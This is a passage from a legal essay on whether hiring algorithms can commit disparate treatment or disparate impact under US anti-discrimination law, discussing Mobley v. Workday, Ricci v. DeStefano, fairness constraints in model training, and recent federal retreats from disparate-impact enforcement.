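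Many reports called this the agency's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the program only compared a date of birth with a cut-off. The program had no more intent than a neural network has, but somebody had configured it to reject older applicants, which was enough for a straightforward disparate treatment claim. Anna's model is a harder case because it has no comparable instruction.

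### A purpose hidden in the design

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) uses "masking" to mean deliberate discrimination disguised as ordinary model-building. A prejudiced developer can choose unrepresentative training data, features that separate the groups, or a target outcome that one group is less likely to achieve.

The choice of outcome is the hardest of these to spot. Suppose that 60% of the sales company's men and 60% of its women met their targets. Of the employees who met them, 90% of the men but only 50% of the women never took more than a month's leave. A manager who wants fewer women redefines a successful employee as one who met the target and never took more than a month's leave. The success rates are now 54% for men and 30% for women. Training will give weight to whatever on the form distinguishes men from women, although the manager has added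 no feature and the inputs still omit sex.

If the manager chose this definition in order to exclude women, it is disparate treatment under existing law, just like the choice of a date in Oklahoma's grandfather clause. That intent is hard to prove, because the manager will say that long absences cost money, and someone who never thought about women could have chosen the same definition. A plaintiff would look for evidence of how the company chose it, such as an email or an earlier definition the company dropped after seeing how many women that definition selected. Barocas and Selbst think that discrimination by data mining is almost always unintentional, so masking will account for few of the cases in which a model disadvantages a group.

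A prejudiced person can also influence a model without designing it. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's service in the Army Reserve made reports that led a senior manager, who did not share their hostility, to fire him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of such hostility, intends to cause the dismissal, and does cause it. The statute in the case protects members of the armed forces, but it uses the same "motivating factor" language as Title VII.

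Anna could try to use this ruling against the managers who gave women the poor territories. If they acted out of prejudice, that prejudice lowered women's sales, and the model learned the deduction from those sales. But *Staub* requires an intention to cause the adverse action, and the managers meant to disadvantage the women then working for them, not an applicant years later. The argument is stronger when the prejudice and the rejection are closer together. If a recruiter keeps rejecting Black candidates and the software responds by recommending fewer of them for the same jobs, the recruiter gets the result he wanted.

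### What the judge held in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. By his account, every company rejected him. One of the jobs matched the work he was already doing as a contractor for the same firm. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for intentional discrimination by race and age and for disparate impact by race, age and disability.

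In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She did not find that software cannot discriminate intentionally, or that Workday's software had no information about Mobley's race.

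Lin rejected Workday's argument that the intentional discrimination claims must fail because Mobley never said he had disclosed his race or age. Mobley's résumé showed a long work history, a graduation date of 1995 and a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men. She wrote that a court could plausibly infer from these details that Workday's tools "could perceive" that he was African American and over forty. She also accepted that he had adequately alleged he was qualified.

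The claims failed only because Mobley had given no specific facts suggesting that Workday *intended* its tools to discriminate. He argued that Workday knew the tools had discriminatory effects, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Lin, had held that knowing about adverse consequences is not enough to show intent. It had repeated that rule less than three weeks earlier, in a case about Uber's use of passengers' ratings. Lin did not let Mobley amend his complaint again, since he had already had a chance to improve it. But she said he could ask to restore the claims if discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, revealed discriminatory intent.

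So Workday defeated the intentional claims without establishing that its tools ignored race, and the court's reasoning did not rely on the absence of a race field. The ruling does not support the idea that treatment parity rules out disparate treatment. It does not help Anna much either, because the court treated a model's ability to detect a protected attribute as separate from anyone's intention to act on it.

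The order also addresses whose intent matters when a vendor supplies the model. Workday argued that the employment statutes did not cover it because it only supplied software. Lin disagreed, because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college, without its customers knowing. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless they knew this. If the statutes did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable.

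Not every supplier is an agent. Lin gave the example of an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes those over forty. The maker of the spreadsheet program takes no part in deciding whom to hire, so only the employer's purpose counts.

Treating a vendor as its customer's agent solves the problem when the vendor knew about the discrimination and the customer didn't. It doesn't help an applicant if nobody at either company knew, which may be the usual situation when a model learns its rule from data.

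### Keeping a model after learning what it does

Suppose an auditor tells the sales company that the model recommends 30% of men and 15% of women, and the company renews its contract anyway. It now knows about the effect and has chosen to keep using the model.

Under *Feeney*, renewing the model with knowledge of its effect on women still does not establish a discriminatory purpose, because the company may be keeping it in spite of that effect. The Ninth Circuit's rule on awareness, which Lin applied to a private company, leads to the same result under Title VII. Renewal becomes suspicious only when combined with other evidence, such as the company's unexplained refusal to use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

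But suppose the auditor also reports that the model deducts five points from anyone who lists a *women's* club. If the company keeps the deduction, it can no longer say that no person adopted the rule. Anna can argue that the company knowingly adopted a policy that refers to sex, and after *Johnson Controls* a benign motive does not make such a policy neutral. The same kind of report would be much less useful to an applicant marked down because of a postcode, because a rule about postcodes does not refer to ethnicity.

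Applicants may never see such a report. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over data from its bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday had not given up the privilege by saying publicly that it tests its products. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that defends employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests.

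Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so she considered the reports relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. Even if the reports show that Workday knew of disparities, Mobley will still need evidence that it wanted them.

### "Because of" without a guilty mind

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for a person who intended to discriminate. Charles Sullivan's *Employing AI* (2018) explores whether an employer that leaves its hiring to a program could violate Title VII if the program chooses based on race or sex but has no motive. The statute forbids rejecting a person "because of" her sex, and her sex can cause the rejection without anyone having a motive. This reading fits the causal view of discrimination that Hellman defends.

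The best argument for holding an employer liable for its model's decisions is that it should not be able to escape liability simply by automating a recruiter's job. If a recruiter rejects women because they are women, the company is liable even if its directors knew nothing about it, because the recruiter's reasons count as the company's. The company then replaces him with a model that learned from his decisions. The model rejects the same women based on the same clues to their sex, and removing those clues would change the results, but there is no longer a person whose reasons the law can attribute to the company.

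Lin used a similar argument to bring Workday within the statutes. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws", and that courts look at the function an employer has delegated, not at how the agent performs it. For the intentional discrimination claims, however, she asked what Workday had intended, not what its software had done. The two rulings are compatible if Title VII makes companies responsible for their software but requires intent for one kind of claim, though someone who holds the causal view would call them inconsistent.

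The law on damages supports that reading. Section 1981a of Title 42 allows compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII only for "unlawful intentional discrimination" and expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. Congress evidently thought that intent distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. A defender of the causal view can answer that *Manhart* counts as intentional discrimination even though the department bore women no ill will. That case differs from the sales company's because the department intended to use sex and nobody at the company did.

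The causal view also needs a limit, since almost every disparate impact has causes connected to race or sex. It could be confined to models shown to rely on an internal representation of the attribute, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiment with historically Black colleges. That would cover a model that acts as a prejudiced recruiter does, but not one that rewards experience. A legislature or higher court could reasonably adopt this limit, but a trial judge who follows Lin's reasoning would dismiss the claim unless the applicant could also identify a person who intended the result.

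### Other complaints

In 2025, Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Harper, who is Black, applied for about 150 technology jobs and alleges that the company's screening software relied on colleges, work histories and zip codes that stand in for race. Lin thought that clues like these could reveal an applicant's race. Her ruling does not bind the Michigan court where Harper sued, but if that court follows it, he will also need facts about somebody's purpose.

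The federal government had a stronger basis for alleging intent in 2022, when the Justice Department brought its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It accused Meta of both disparate treatment and disparate impact in deciding which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. For disparate treatment, it alleged that Meta had deliberately classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them. Meta settled at once, agreeing to pay a $115,054 civil penalty and to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements, so no court ruled on the theory.

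The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in 2025 in a District of Columbia court, alleging that Meta's system steered for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users. The District's Human Rights Act also prohibits practices with a discriminatory effect, so a plaintiff there can win without showing that anyone at the company intended to discriminate by race.

In a suit filed on July 13, 2026, Meta workers allege that the company chose whom to lay off partly by using activity-monitoring data and rankings produced with the help of algorithms (Marbella, 2026, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*). People with certain disabilities, or on approved medical or family leave, would score lower on such measures. If Meta knew it was counting weeks of approved leave as weeks of low activity, the workers could argue that it had penalised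 the leave itself. If it bought a productivity score without checking how the vendor calculated it, they would face the same difficulty as Mobley.

### Mobley's case without the intentional claims

*Mobley* has grown since 2024 as a disparate impact case. In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim if they had used Workday's platform since September 2020 and been refused a recommendation. She found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The court could decide for all of these applicants together whether that system disadvantages people over forty. Workday had warned that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that this was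 no reason not to notify them of the case. The standard at this stage is lenient, and she did not decide whether the system discriminates.

In March 2026, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* confirmed that the federal age discrimination statute protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under that statute, according to Law360's page on the case.

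Between those rulings, on June 22, Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday could therefore be liable for its own conduct there, even if the applicants live elsewhere and no one proves that its customers broke the law. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it.

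The same ruling let Jill Hughes, an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, pursue a disability discrimination claim. She alleges that hiring tools can detect medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of their "inferred health status". Workday maintains that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not traits such as race, age or disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This argument from treatment parity does not answer Hughes's allegation, because an employment gap can be relevant to qualifications and also suggest illness.

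On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

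### The federal government withdraws from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump, in Executive Order 14281, told agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024 but, as Seyfarth Shaw notes, had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. It has since changed its enforcement priorities to match the order.

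In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that applies to recipients of federal money. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI. So if a police department funded by the Justice Department uses a model that burdens one race more than others, residents cannot bring the disparate impact claim that the Justice Department has given up.

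The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed in November 2025, proposing to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, criticized the EEOC's guidance on Title VII. Three days later, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create any disparate impact liability.

These opinions do not bind judges, and Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can reverse them. Rejected job applicants can still sue under many state laws and under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute. Tenants and home buyers can rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on housing. Borrowers are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact, and lenders can now cite the government's view that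 it does not.

Some states are moving in the other direction. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Under such a law, an applicant who alleges disparate treatment may still have to prove intent.

### Does disparate impact law suit algorithms?

Many scholars have argued that disparate impact law fits algorithms badly. Pauline Kim, for example, wrote in 2017 that its elements do not neatly fit data-driven hiring. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler argue instead that the law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers for whom courts designed it.

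Kim and Eisler contrast algorithms with the managers in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). The plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million women, but Wal-Mart had left pay and promotion to the discretion of thousands of local managers. The Supreme Court held that the women had not identified a common way of exercising that discretion. A model applies the same criteria to everybody, so plaintiffs can name it as the practice that harmed them. Kim and Eisler cite Lin's phrase "unified policy" as evidence that courts will accept this argument.

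The later steps also become easier for the applicants. A company that relies on a model has to explain why it needs these features with these weights, while a manager can defend a "holistic judgment" in vague terms. The company's task is harder still if its own engineers cannot explain the model. The applicants can also test an alternative, which they could not do with a manager's decisions. If they propose dropping a feature or retraining on more representative data, an expert can build the new model and measure the difference.

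This is convincing for a single model that one employer uses in one way, but less so for a product that thousands of employers configure for themselves. That is why Workday, in its November filings, stresses the differences among its tools and among its customers. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of the employer to a prompt could create a racial gap where there had been almost none. If customers' settings have effects that large, each configuration may be a separate practice, and Lin will have to decide how much of the system is common to all the applicants.

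Banks and colleagues regard disparate impact as the main hope for dealing with biased AI, but they are less confident about the company's defence. When past inequality has made two groups differ in the outcome that a model predicts, a more accurate model may produce a larger gap between them, and the company will cite the model's accuracy to justify it. Applicants to the sales company would have to show that its sales figures reflect unequal territories rather than ability, and rerunning the model would not help them show this.

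Losing the intentional claim also limits the remedies available to an applicant. An applicant who proves only disparate impact under Title VII can obtain an order to change the practice and perhaps back pay, but not compensatory or punitive damages. Section 1981, under which Mobley also sued, does not cover disparate impact.

Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on a lack of information. They want employers, lenders and landlords who use algorithms to report outcomes by protected group, and they want regulators to have the right to audit those outcomes. Both reforms depend on public bodies being willing to act on what they find, and federal agencies have just given up the doctrine that would make the figures useful.

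Their remaining proposal needs less from the government. Civil rights groups have long sent pairs of testers to ask about the same apartment, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that a tester who receives false information about housing can sue. Kim and Eisler would extend this to algorithms by letting testers submit invented applications. The applicant who changed her date of birth on iTutorGroup's form ran this kind of test herself. It worked because the software applied a fixed rule to a field she could see, but a tester of Anna's model would first have to guess that changing the word "women's" might matter.

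## Is it disparate treatment to train with protected attributes in order to reduce disparities?

Suppose the sales company's model recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, and the company decides to close the gap before anyone sues. Its engineers take the sex of past employees from payroll records and retrain the model under a constraint like that of Zafar and colleagues, which limits how far scores may vary with sex. The new model never receives an applicant's sex, and it recommends 225 men and 225 women. The old model would have recommended Tom, but the new one rejects him. After *Ames*, he can sue on the same terms as a woman.

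The engineers chose the constraint that kept Tom from getting an interview, whereas nobody at the company chose the deduction that kept Anna from getting one. They chose the constraint for its effect on the numbers of men and women, and their emails probably show this. If disparate treatment depends on intent, a company that tries to correct its model may face a stronger claim than one that leaves the model alone.

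### The ban on adjusting test scores

In the 1980s, public employment offices reported many job seekers' results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, so two applicants with the same raw score could get different results. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in 1991. Section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code forbids employers, whatever their motives, to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores "or otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

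If the sales company's model counts as an employment-related test, this section rules out separate thresholds for men and women. It is less clear whether the section also rules out the constraint. Tom will argue that the company altered the results on the basis of sex, because it retrained the model until the numbers were equal for men and women. He can cite the finding of Lohaus and colleagues that some networks trained for parity behaved as if they had separate thresholds. The company will answer that the section protects "applicants or candidates", and that it altered nobody's score. It settled on a formula before Tom applied and used it for everyone.

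The ban on different cutoffs was hard to interpret from the start. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) considered whether the state could keep adding members of under-represented groups to its lists of eligible candidates, and found the ban unclear enough to consult its legislative history. That history suggested that Congress was worried about passing scores that varied by group, not about longer lists.

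### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop the exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were all white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. The city threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

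In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", and that its wish to avoid a disparate impact suit did not change this. Under Title VII, an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates alone did not meet this standard, and the city had little evidence that the exams were unrelated to the jobs or that an equally valid, less discriminatory test was available.

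*Ricci* counts against the view that treatment parity rules out disparate treatment. New Haven discarded every firefighter's exam results rather than treating each firefighter according to his race, and the trial court ruled for the city partly because the outcome was the same for every candidate. The Supreme Court reversed because the city had discarded the results on account of the race of the people who had done well. The sales company can say that a woman with Tom's form would have received Tom's score, but New Haven lost with a similar argument.

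The Court also considered whether the city could have kept the test results but changed the scoring. One option was "banding", or rounding each score to the nearest whole number and treating equal scores as ties. The city said this would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the vacancies. Rounding applies to everyone, but Kennedy wrote that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have violated section 2000e-2(l), the rule against adjusting scores. Changing the weights of the written and oral exams from 60/40 to 30/70 might well have violated it too. An employer can therefore break this rule with a formula that doesn't use race, if it picks the formula after seeing who would gain.

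The sales company has a kind of evidence that New Haven lacked. It can show that managers gave women the poorer territories, so its sales records understate how much women can sell. This is evidence that the model is a defective measure of ability. The gap alone, with women succeeding at half the rate of men, is about as large as New Haven's and proves just as little. The company would need to have the evidence about territories when it retrains the model, rather than find it after Tom sues.

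### Before the test or after the results

Kennedy added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design the test to "provide a fair opportunity for all individuals". *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, concludes that building fairness in at the design stage is the safest course. A company that corrects its results after seeing them is in New Haven's position.

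The history of the New Haven exams supports the view that such training is not disparate treatment. The consultants interviewed and observed serving officers to learn what the jobs involved, and they deliberately oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Two-thirds of the assessors for the oral exams were members of minorities. Justice Kennedy described these steps with evident approval, but the Court did not rule on them because nobody had challenged them. Still, they were a deliberate use of race at the design stage, similar to collecting extra records from a group that is scarce in the training data.

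Justice Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion but, in a separate concurrence, doubted that the timing matters so much. He wrote that an employer that avoids a quota but intentionally designs its hiring practices to reach the same numbers is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain". No other justice joined his concurrence, but a constraint that requires equal recommendation rates closely fits the practice he described.

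Training a model has features of both stages. Developers train it, test it on old records, measure the gap between groups, tighten the constraint and train it again. They have not yet scored any applicant, so this is design, but they are also choosing a formula by looking at who gains from it. The stages are even harder to separate once the model is in use, because the company may retrain it every year on the previous year's results.

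Pauline Kim, a law professor, replied to Kroll and colleagues in 2017 that *Ricci* does not prevent an employer from auditing a model and changing it for future applicants. Nachbar likewise argues that the law treats rejecting an old model differently from adopting a new one, which gives companies considerable flexibility. But Nachbar also calls it "extremely problematic" to alter a decision process to produce balanced outcomes. Under this approach, the company could presumably retire its model because of the gap, but it would have more trouble defending a replacement built to recommend equal numbers.

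The best reason for distinguishing the company's case from New Haven's is that the firefighters had relied on rules the city announced. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape, and he studied for 8 to 13 hours a day. Tom filled in a form and had no claim to be scored by last year's formula. Banks and colleagues accept that a court could confine *Ricci* to cases like New Haven's, but they think its reasoning could also apply to an employer that retrains a model to narrow a racial gap. If the company scored Tom, looked at the totals and only then changed the formula for his batch of applicants, very little would distinguish its case from New Haven's.

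### Does this kind of training classify anyone?

The argument about timing assumes that the engineers' use of sex counts as treating Tom differently because of his sex, and scholars disagree about that too.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to regard these methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They rely on the Supreme Court's university admissions cases, which required universities to consider each applicant individually and prohibited fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group where Xiang then worked, compares an adjustment that uses race to "a kind of point system". In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan point system that automatically gave minority applicants 20 points.

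The comparison is close for separate thresholds, since lowering a group's threshold has the same effect as giving its members points. It is looser for a parity constraint. No applicant to the sales company gets points for being a woman, although applicants might get points for having long hair, as in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues.

Ho and Xiang suggest a different defence, based on cases about government contracts. According to Stanford HAI, which reported on their work, this line of cases has long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences. The government body generally has to be remedying discrimination for which it bears some responsibility, so a company that borrowed this defence would have to match its adjustment to its own past conduct. The defence would suit the sales company, whose managers caused the problem, but not a vendor that sells one model to hundreds of employers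 with different histories.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) argues that when employers voluntarily train with race under a fairness constraint, the practice ought to survive both *Ricci* and the ban on race-norming. Bent also thinks that at least some forms of it ought to be constitutional when public bodies use them to reduce the effects of past discrimination. People sometimes cite him as an opponent of fairness constraints because he considers such training race-based treatment. Older Title VII cases support his defence of the practice. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which the Supreme Court has never overruled, the Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce.

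In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim (2022) objects to calling debiasing affirmative action, the label used by Bent and by Ho and Xiang. She argues that people who use it concede that debiasing discriminates against white people and so needs a weighty justification. They also treat the uncorrected model as a neutral measure of merit, when it reflects its creators' choices. In her view, developers can take race into account when they correct a model without classifying anybody by race.

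Anna's deduction shows why this is persuasive. If the engineers compare men's and women's scores, find the five-point deduction and remove it, they have used data on sex to find an error. The corrected model applies the same rule to everyone and no longer considers women's clubs. A man who now loses an interview to Anna has lost only the advantage the error gave him.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that some uses of protected attributes within algorithms are not disparate treatment, in particular uses that make predictions more accurate. Her argument can cover even a model that receives the attribute at prediction time. Suppose that career gaps predict poor sales among men but not among women. A model given each applicant's sex could count gaps only against men, which would make its predictions more accurate for both groups. The company would be using sex to decide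 how much a career gap reveals about an applicant. Even if Hellman is right about disparate treatment in general, using sex this way in a hiring test would be risky under section 2000e-2(l).

Kim's argument is convincing when a correction removes an error that affected one group. It is less convincing when the developer requires equal rates and training achieves them by teaching the model to favor long hair. The finished model still applies the same criteria to everyone, but so did Oklahoma's grandfather clause. The developer did not choose hair length as a proxy for sex, but did require a result that the model could reach only by using some proxy.

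Xiang (2021) would separate these cases by allowing techniques that use a protected attribute to cancel its causal effect in the data. The company could then correct for the territories, which women received because they were women. It is less clear that it could equalize rates if part of the gap came from differences in experience that the company did not cause. Xiang acknowledges that causation is hard to infer from correlation, and a company with poor records may be unable to tell how much of the gap it caused.

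### What the Supreme Court has decided since

Most of these scholars wrote before the Supreme Court became more hostile to deliberate uses of race. None of its recent decisions on the use of race concerned a model or interpreted Title VII, so anyone who applies them to Tom's case is arguing by analogy.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It applied the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, so the ruling directly governs public bodies and organisations that receive federal money. Admissions officers at both universities could see an applicant's race and count it in the applicant's favour, which a model without a race field cannot do. But the decision weakens one of Bent's defences, because it confined the remedial use of race to specific, identified instances of past unlawful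 discrimination. A state agency could no longer justify its training method by citing inequality in society at large.

A dispute about a Virginia high school more closely resembles training with a parity constraint. In 2020 the Fairfax County School Board changed admissions at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school. It dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. Application evaluators did not know anyone's race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, and the Coalition for TJ sued, alleging that the board had intended to change the school's racial balance.

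A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, partly because Asian American applicants still had better chances of admission than applicants as a whole. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented from the refusal, arguing that a policy that is neutral on its face can be intentional race discrimination if officials adopt it to change a school's racial composition. If a majority of the Court came to agree with him, a public body that had trained its model to produce a particular racial mix could not defend itself by showing that the model ignores race at prediction time.

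In April 2026 the Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts found that a map with only one probably violated the Voting Rights Act by diluting Black votes. Other voters challenged the new map. The Court ruled that the alleged dilution did not justify drawing a district by race, and that the relevant part of the Act imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Congress had amended the Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs would not have to prove discriminatory purpose. In dissent, Justice Kagan accused the majority of turning Congress's effects test back into a purpose test. In June an unsigned order applying *Callais* referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

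Banks and colleagues point out that *Callais* does not explicitly change disparate impact law under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. They fear that courts will extend its reasoning to other statutes, because the Voting Rights Act was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction ever to pay attention to racial effects. If even that instruction could not justify a race-conscious response, the less explicit basis for disparate impact in other statutes may not either.

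The Justice Department extended the reasoning within weeks. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 9 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. It treats disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It also sides with Alito in the dispute over neutral rules, arguing that a facially neutral step taken to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the members of the group who are "balanced down".

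The lawyers cite *Callais* and Alito's dissent for that proposition, but the dissent is not law and *Callais* concerned districts drawn openly by race. The lawyers' opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers, but it does guide the agencies. On June 30 the EEOC voted to rescind guidelines that had encouraged voluntary affirmative action, and it later sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring practices for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

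The constitutional cases are also of limited use for Tom because they are about race, and courts examine classifications by sex less strictly under the Constitution. Title VII makes no such distinction. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2011 decision in which a federal appeals court applied *Ricci* to sex as well as race.

### What the company could do instead

Besides imposing a parity constraint, the company can audit the model by group, collect better data, or choose whichever of two equally accurate models produces smaller disparities. The legal risk of each option depends on which uses of protected attributes count as disparate treatment.

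| View | Where it draws the line | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues | Between designing a system and correcting its results | It should make any change before it scores applicants |
| Bent | Between training that uses the attribute and training that does not | A parity constraint needs a justification, which a voluntary programme can have |
| Hellman | Between using an attribute and treating someone worse because of it | Uses that improve accuracy are easiest to defend |
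| Pauline Kim | Between learning from group data and classifying individuals | Any of the four may be lawful if the finished rule classifies nobody |
| Ho and Xiang | At adjustments that use the attribute | A parity constraint is affirmative action and should match the company's own past discrimination |
| Office of Legal Counsel | At the purpose of changing the balance between groups | Even a neutral model is suspect if the company chose it for that purpose |

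An audit by group uses the protected attribute to measure a gap and changes nobody's score. That isn't disparate treatment under any of these views. In *Ricci*, the Court said that the size of New Haven's gap had compelled the city to take a hard look at its exams. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the EEOC's guidelines force employers into such studies and so bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice. But it objects to the pressure, not to the studies themselves, and it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination.

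Companies may avoid audits anyway. Xiang reported in 2021 that fear of liability was discouraging developers from measuring bias, let alone correcting it. The June opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On July 21 the EEOC also voted two to one to propose ending a requirement, in place since 1966, that larger companies report the race and sex of their workers each year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the requirement may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). The reports count employees, not rejected applicants, so they cannot replace an audit of a model, but they can show that one is needed. Judge Beeler ordered Workday to hand over records of this kind.

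**Collecting better data.** The sales company can add each past employee's territory to its records and train the model on sales relative to what the territory would normally yield. This may be its safest remedy, because the calculation doesn't use anyone's sex and a man who had a poor territory benefits in the same way as a woman who had one. Even if the company looked for the problem because women were doing badly, the correction makes the model a more accurate measure of how well people sell.

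Collecting more records of women is also fairly safe, given what the Court said about the consultants in New Haven. Reweighting the existing records is different because it uses sex to change what the model learns from each person, for example by counting every successful woman twice. Banks and colleagues give reweighting as an example of a response that a court could find discriminatory under *Ricci*. A company that reweights because its data contain too few women for good predictions has a better defense than one that picks the weights to reach a target.

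**Choosing between equally accurate models.** Suppose the engineers train two models that predict sales equally well. One recommends 300 men and 150 women, and the other 250 men and 200 women. If the company picks the second because the gap between men and women is smaller, sex has influenced the choice, even though neither model used sex in training or prediction.

It would be strange if this were unlawful, since an employer can lose a disparate impact case for refusing an equally good model with a smaller disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees that such a refusal can support a strong inference of discrimination. Yet on its view of neutral rules, an employer also discriminates if it adopts the alternative *in order to* change the balance between groups. These positions are hard to reconcile, at least for an employer that is candid about its reasons. *Ricci* offers a way to reconcile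 them, because the Court rejected the view that complying with Title VII's disparate impact provisions can never justify what its disparate treatment provisions would otherwise forbid.

In practice, it is hard to decide when two models are equally accurate. If one is correct on 71.2% of 2,000 old records and the other on 71.0%, each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. A model that is clearly less accurate is harder to defend. Banks and colleagues warn about that case, in which an employer adopts a model that reduces both the racial gap and accuracy.

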